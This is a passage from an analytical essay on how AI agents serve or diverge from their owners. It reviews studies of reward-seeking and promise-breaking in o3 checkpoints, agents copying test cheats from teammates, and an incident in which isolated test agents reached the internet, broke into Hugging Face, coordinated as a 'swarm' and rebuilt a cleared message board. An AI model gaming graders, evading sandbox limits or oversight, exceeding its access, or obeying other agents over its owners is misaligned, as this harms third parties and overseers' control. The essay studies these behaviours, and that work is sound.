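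AI agents could make such commitments more credible than human managers can. An owner could publish her agent's objective and let rivals test a copy of the agent, which nobody can do with a manager. But she could also rewrite the agent's instructions in seconds, so rivals would have to trust that she was using the published version. A goal that comes from the developer's training is harder for her to change. Collina and colleagues also rely on this kind of commitment, and compare it to deploying a model with fixed weights.

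A goal that is hard to revoke is also hard to correct. If firm 2 went out of business, owner 1 would want to sell 6 units and earn 36. Her agent would still value sales, so it would sell 7.5 units and earn 33.75. The loss is small here, but it would last as long as the agent did. Owners could this way fill an economy with agents that value growth for its own sake, even if training worked as intended.

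Research on delegation to machines also suggests that people may not give agents the goals they would pursue themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, and other research in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

Owners may also delegate to the same provider. In the example where firms choose how much to sell, a provider that coordinated both firms' agents could have each firm sell 3 units and earn 18. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that systems that let AI agents match buyers with sellers and set prices can also make tacit coordination easier. Owners would then gain at buyers' expense, as long as the provider acted in the owners' interest. As with Pinter's single controller, a provider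 with aims of its own may divert more or less than many separate agents would.

### When winning work is a way to spread

Bidding, advice and strategic delegation don't change the agents' goals, but competition to reproduce changes which goals are common. The two are easy to confuse because an AI system may reproduce by winning work, if developers make more copies of the systems that customers choose.

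Suppose a job costs any agent 10 to do and the owner can see whether the agent does the work, so an ordinary agent charges 10. Another system would gain something worth 4 from the job itself, such as access to the owner's data or a part in training later systems, so it offers to do the work for 6. The owner hires it and saves 4. An economist who looked only at the payment would find no rent.

Suppose that one in 1,000 systems is initially of this type. In each round, every owner compares two systems chosen at random, and developers replace the loser with a copy of the winner. After ten rounds, about 64% of systems are of this type, and every owner who hired one has paid 6 instead of 10. Whether these owners regret it depends on what the systems do with the access they sought. Low rents are therefore not good evidence that agents' goals are losing influence, and an influence-seeking system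 of the kind Christiano described would have good reason to accept low pay.

The same process could favour owners. If they chose the system that was easiest to check, and systems could not fake this, most systems would be easy to check after ten rounds. But an individual owner may accept a system that is harder to check if it is cheaper, much as the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model would accept a suspect machine at a discount.

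| Who competes | For what | Whose goals gain | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents with different goals | An owner's work | The owner's | Comparing agents is costly, or the work has a hidden value to them |
| Copies with one shared goal | An owner's work | The copies' | An outsider also bids |
| AI advisers with opposing biases | Influence over a user's decision | The user's | All the advisers share a bias |
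| Owners whose agents choose how much to sell | Sales | Buyers', and those of an owner who delegates alone | One provider coordinates the agents |
| Owners whose agents set prices | Sales | The owners', at buyers' expense | Rivals cannot see the agents' goals |
| AI systems that make or inspire copies | Computing power and electricity | Those of whichever systems spread fastest | People control which systems get copied |

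## Evidence on whether owners can set their agents' goals

An owner who chooses an agent for its goal, whether faithful or deliberately aggressive, depends on training to have produced that goal. Christiano assumed in 2014 that owners would eventually be able to set their machines' values. In Pinter's model, by contrast, every agent gives some weight to a proxy score. Researchers have since tested what language models learn to pursue, and agents at OpenAI provided unplanned evidence in July 2026.

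### Gaming a task and holding a lasting goal

An agent can misuse its owner's resources without having any purpose beyond its assigned task. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat program had no concept of a reward and just repeated what had worked.

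Meinke contrasts this with reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and does it. If a reward-seeking model could fake a passing result but expects a grader to notice, it does the work properly. An owner who looked only at the work could not tell this model from one that shared her goals.

Neither kind of behaviour requires a lasting goal like that of Christiano's influence-seeking systems. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it generally have no common goal, and many such systems would be satisfied with few resources. In the earlier model with two stocks of wealth, agents like this would cost their owners something every year but save nothing. Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman systems of this type to pose an enormous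 risk of loss of control.

### Whose preferences a model follows

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

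A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to test cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

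The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training one copy of each version on about 9,000 invented memos, articles and papers, in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so nothing else would lead a copy to favour either one. If each copy then wrote code in the style it associated with the grader, the grader's preferences had more influence than the users'.

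Højmark and colleagues repeated this for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. Between the earliest and latest versions, the grader gained influence relative to each of the other three, while the balance among those three changed little. The grader's gain was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

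Another version of the experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and leaders who insisted on honesty, and others described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise with each set of documents.

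| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold in the early version and about 68-fold in the late version. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. But it mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader cared about honesty.

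In one sense, the late version was easier to control, but only for whoever ran the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that checks a working system as a grader, so an owner who tests her agents' work could gain some of this influence. She would get whatever her tests measured, perhaps only while her agents expected to be tested.

The study shows reward-seeking on short tasks but does not show a lasting goal. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later, and the test cannot distinguish these motives. The difference matters to owners because only a model with the second motive has a reason to accumulate resources.

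### How far the result can be trusted

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one set of short tasks, the grader's average influence on a neutral choice of style rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents did not cover that kind of cheating, so the models had apparently learned a broader habit of pleasing graders.

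The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may mean, as vigji concludes, that Olmo 3's training did not make it a reward-seeker. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the model had not absorbed the documents.

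Most owners will also rent models that have had safety training, so the 87% figure is a poor guide to the products they use. Safety training might still leave a model seeking reward. If such a model learns only that graders reward honesty in certain situations, it will do well on tests of honesty and may behave differently elsewhere.

Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of these cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

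### Why training might favour the grader

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. It suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, and test it on several models and training methods.

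A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety in training could favour reward-seeking. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. A specialised habit helps with one kind of task and grows 5% stronger each time that kind comes up. The habit of working out what the grader will reward helps with every task, so it grows 5% stronger every round, but it starts a thousandth as strong as each specialised habit.

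| Kinds of task | Growth of each specialised habit | Growth of the grader habit | Final strength of the grader habit relative to a specialised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,300 times | 17,300 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 132 times | 17,300 times | 0.13 |
| 4 | 11 times | 17,300 times | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 17,300 times | 6.5 |

However, doing what the developers intended is also a general habit, so the variety of tasks alone does not explain why a model would do what the grader rewards when the two conflict. Tasks that the grader scores wrongly can explain it. Suppose the grader is wrong in 1% of 10,000 training rounds, and each of those rounds makes the habit of doing what the grader rewards 5% stronger relative to the intended habit. By the end, its relative strength has grown by a factor of 1.05^100, or about 132. If the grader is wrong in only 0.1% of rounds, the factor is about 1.6.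 On these numbers, developers who want to install the intended goal should focus more on removing bad graders than on adding new tasks.

Rewarding the wrong behaviour may also affect what a model does outside the task. Earlier research that Højmark and colleagues cite found that training models on overt reward hacking led them to misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. A partial remedy is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that doing it is no longer disobedience. This can also have unwanted effects.

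Training can also spread traits that developers want. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction broadly improved results on other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, with only 100 training steps. The model also improved on subjects outside the training and became harder to lead astray by assigning it a bad persona. Effects on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the synthetic training data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

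This evidence supports a modest form of Christiano's premise, that developers can influence models' general dispositions. It does not show that developers can install a particular goal and know that they have succeeded, since a model whose only goal was a high score could pass many of the same tests. Most capital owners are also not developers. The investor with the $100 million company can choose among trained models and write instructions, but did not choose the graders used in training.

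### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Even if training produces a well-behaved agent, that agent may behave differently after seeing what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could fail honestly, report the bad test or cheat.

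When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' submitted code, with labels showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for two other models.

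| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row came from a sentence in the experiments' instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence cheated. An owner could therefore encourage cheating just by explaining how she checks the work.

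Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An owner's choice of model can therefore make a large difference, although models may rank differently in other settings. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission for other agents to cheat and also shows them how. Both explanations have some support. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the recorded outcome mattered. But 68% is still high for a cheat that was recorded as punished. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats, 59 cheated anyway. Owners who catch a cheat should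 probably remove it from any record that other agents can read, though Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When a team's record contained one cheat that the system had not labeled as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. These agents could only object to cheating, whereas Chassang's simulated farms could refuse to trade with a bad partner.

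Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, a single planted cheater raised the rate of cheating to 11% in the next round and 30% three rounds after that. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so part of the difference between 44% and 2% may be due to the problem the agents had rather than the neighbours they could see.

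Rule-breaking spread much faster than in Ely and Szentes's economy, where deviant machines gain a little in each generation. Agents did not have to copy themselves or win resources, because seeing one example was enough. The habit was also much less durable, since it lasted within a conversation but did not clearly pass to a new agent. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record, 70% of those that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat broke the rule, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance.

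Vaid's experiments show agents gaming tasks and copying one another, but not pursuing a lasting goal. They also suggest an inexpensive precaution for owners: start new jobs with new agents and limit what they inherit. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. No one knows how often a first cheat arises among agents in real companies.

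### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find security weaknesses. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. Later they gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

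Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved between July 7 and 13. Redwood Research notes that they took no payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats.

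That effort did not raise the agents' scores, but the owner lost computing time and another company suffered a break-in. Some agents had read a public description of the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so many of the agents already had what they needed. The prices that restrain Pinter's agents cannot correct such a mistake about what raises a score.

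Most of this was gaming a task on a very large scale. OpenAI had said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced them. This fits the finding about o3, although here the researchers observed the behaviour after the fact and did not vary anything.

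Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect information and access that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". They divided the work, asked one another for help and pooled computing power from runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also accumulated resources, at least for a few days, because what one agent obtained could remain available to others through the message board.

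The incident does not show that the agents had a lasting goal. Agents trying to pass the same difficult test have a reason to share whatever might help, so their behavior can be explained without a goal that outlasts the test. But the incident weakens the reassuring claim that reward-seekers have no common goal. Agents that began with separate tasks acted for a while as if they had one, and a shared record partly served the role that a shared long-term purpose would serve in Christiano's scenario.

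### What the incident implies for owners

OpenAI owned the computers and the models, and could have shut the agents down at any time. The first message appeared during training on May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They unintentionally cleared the message board while making other repairs, and agents soon rebuilt it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, almost ten weeks after the first message.

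Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it used its rights as owner to stop the tests, lock away the main model and delay other training. It had formal authority throughout, but despite its expertise it lost real authority until somebody put the evidence together. The investor with the $100 million company would probably have taken longer to do so, since she did not build the agents and has no security team of that size.

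Limits on individual agents may also be weaker than they look. If an owner gives each of 1,200 agents a small computing budget, the agents could pool their budgets and attempt a project hundreds of times as large as any one of them could alone. The owner therefore needs to limit what the agents can do together, which means monitoring the connections between them as well as each agent's computing use.

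Impossible assignments were another cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort, some tried riskier methods. A broad instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million could have the same effect if there is no honest way to do it. Permission to give up would help, but many of Vaid's agents cheated despite having it.

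Both the test and the main model were unusual. The agents had been told to break into software, had fewer safeguards than a commercial product, and included an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An agent that orders supplies for a shop is less able to do such damage and has less reason to try. But OpenAI warns that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

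### Agents that take goals from other agents

An agent that bargains for its owner has to read what the other side writes without adopting the other side's aims. OpenAI reports that the Hugging Face agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent recognised that it would be harming a real company without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

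Vaid found that when a cheat was already visible in the record, a message from the cheater recommending it did not make agents more likely to cheat. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. Agents were also somewhat more likely to copy a cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

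In both cases the other agents were colleagues or seemed to be, and an agent might be warier of a supplier that openly wants a higher price. But an owner would be unwise to rely on that wariness. If an agent assumes it may accept whatever other agents have accepted, a supplier could show it a list of deals in which other buyers' agents had agreed to generous terms. The owner can reduce the risk by setting the agent's price limits outside the conversation, in a system the agent cannot change, and by requiring her own approval for any new objective the agent adopts.
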